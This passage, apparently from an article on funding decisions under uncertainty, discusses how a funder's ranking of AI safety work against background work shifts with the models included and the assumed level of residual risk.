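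This method's results also depend on which models the funder includes. Thorstad warns that if researchers overlooked three important factors in earlier estimates, they have probably overlooked others. For example, adding a model in which most AI safety research accidentally speeds up dangerous AI could make AI work the riskiest choice in the table.

Finding the point where the ranking flips can show which uncertainties are worth studying. With the costs in the table, background work overtakes AI work when residual risk is above about 80%. If a funder is sure that the true figure lies between 10% and 50%, narrowing that range wouldn't change the choice, so they should investigate what each programme can achieve instead.
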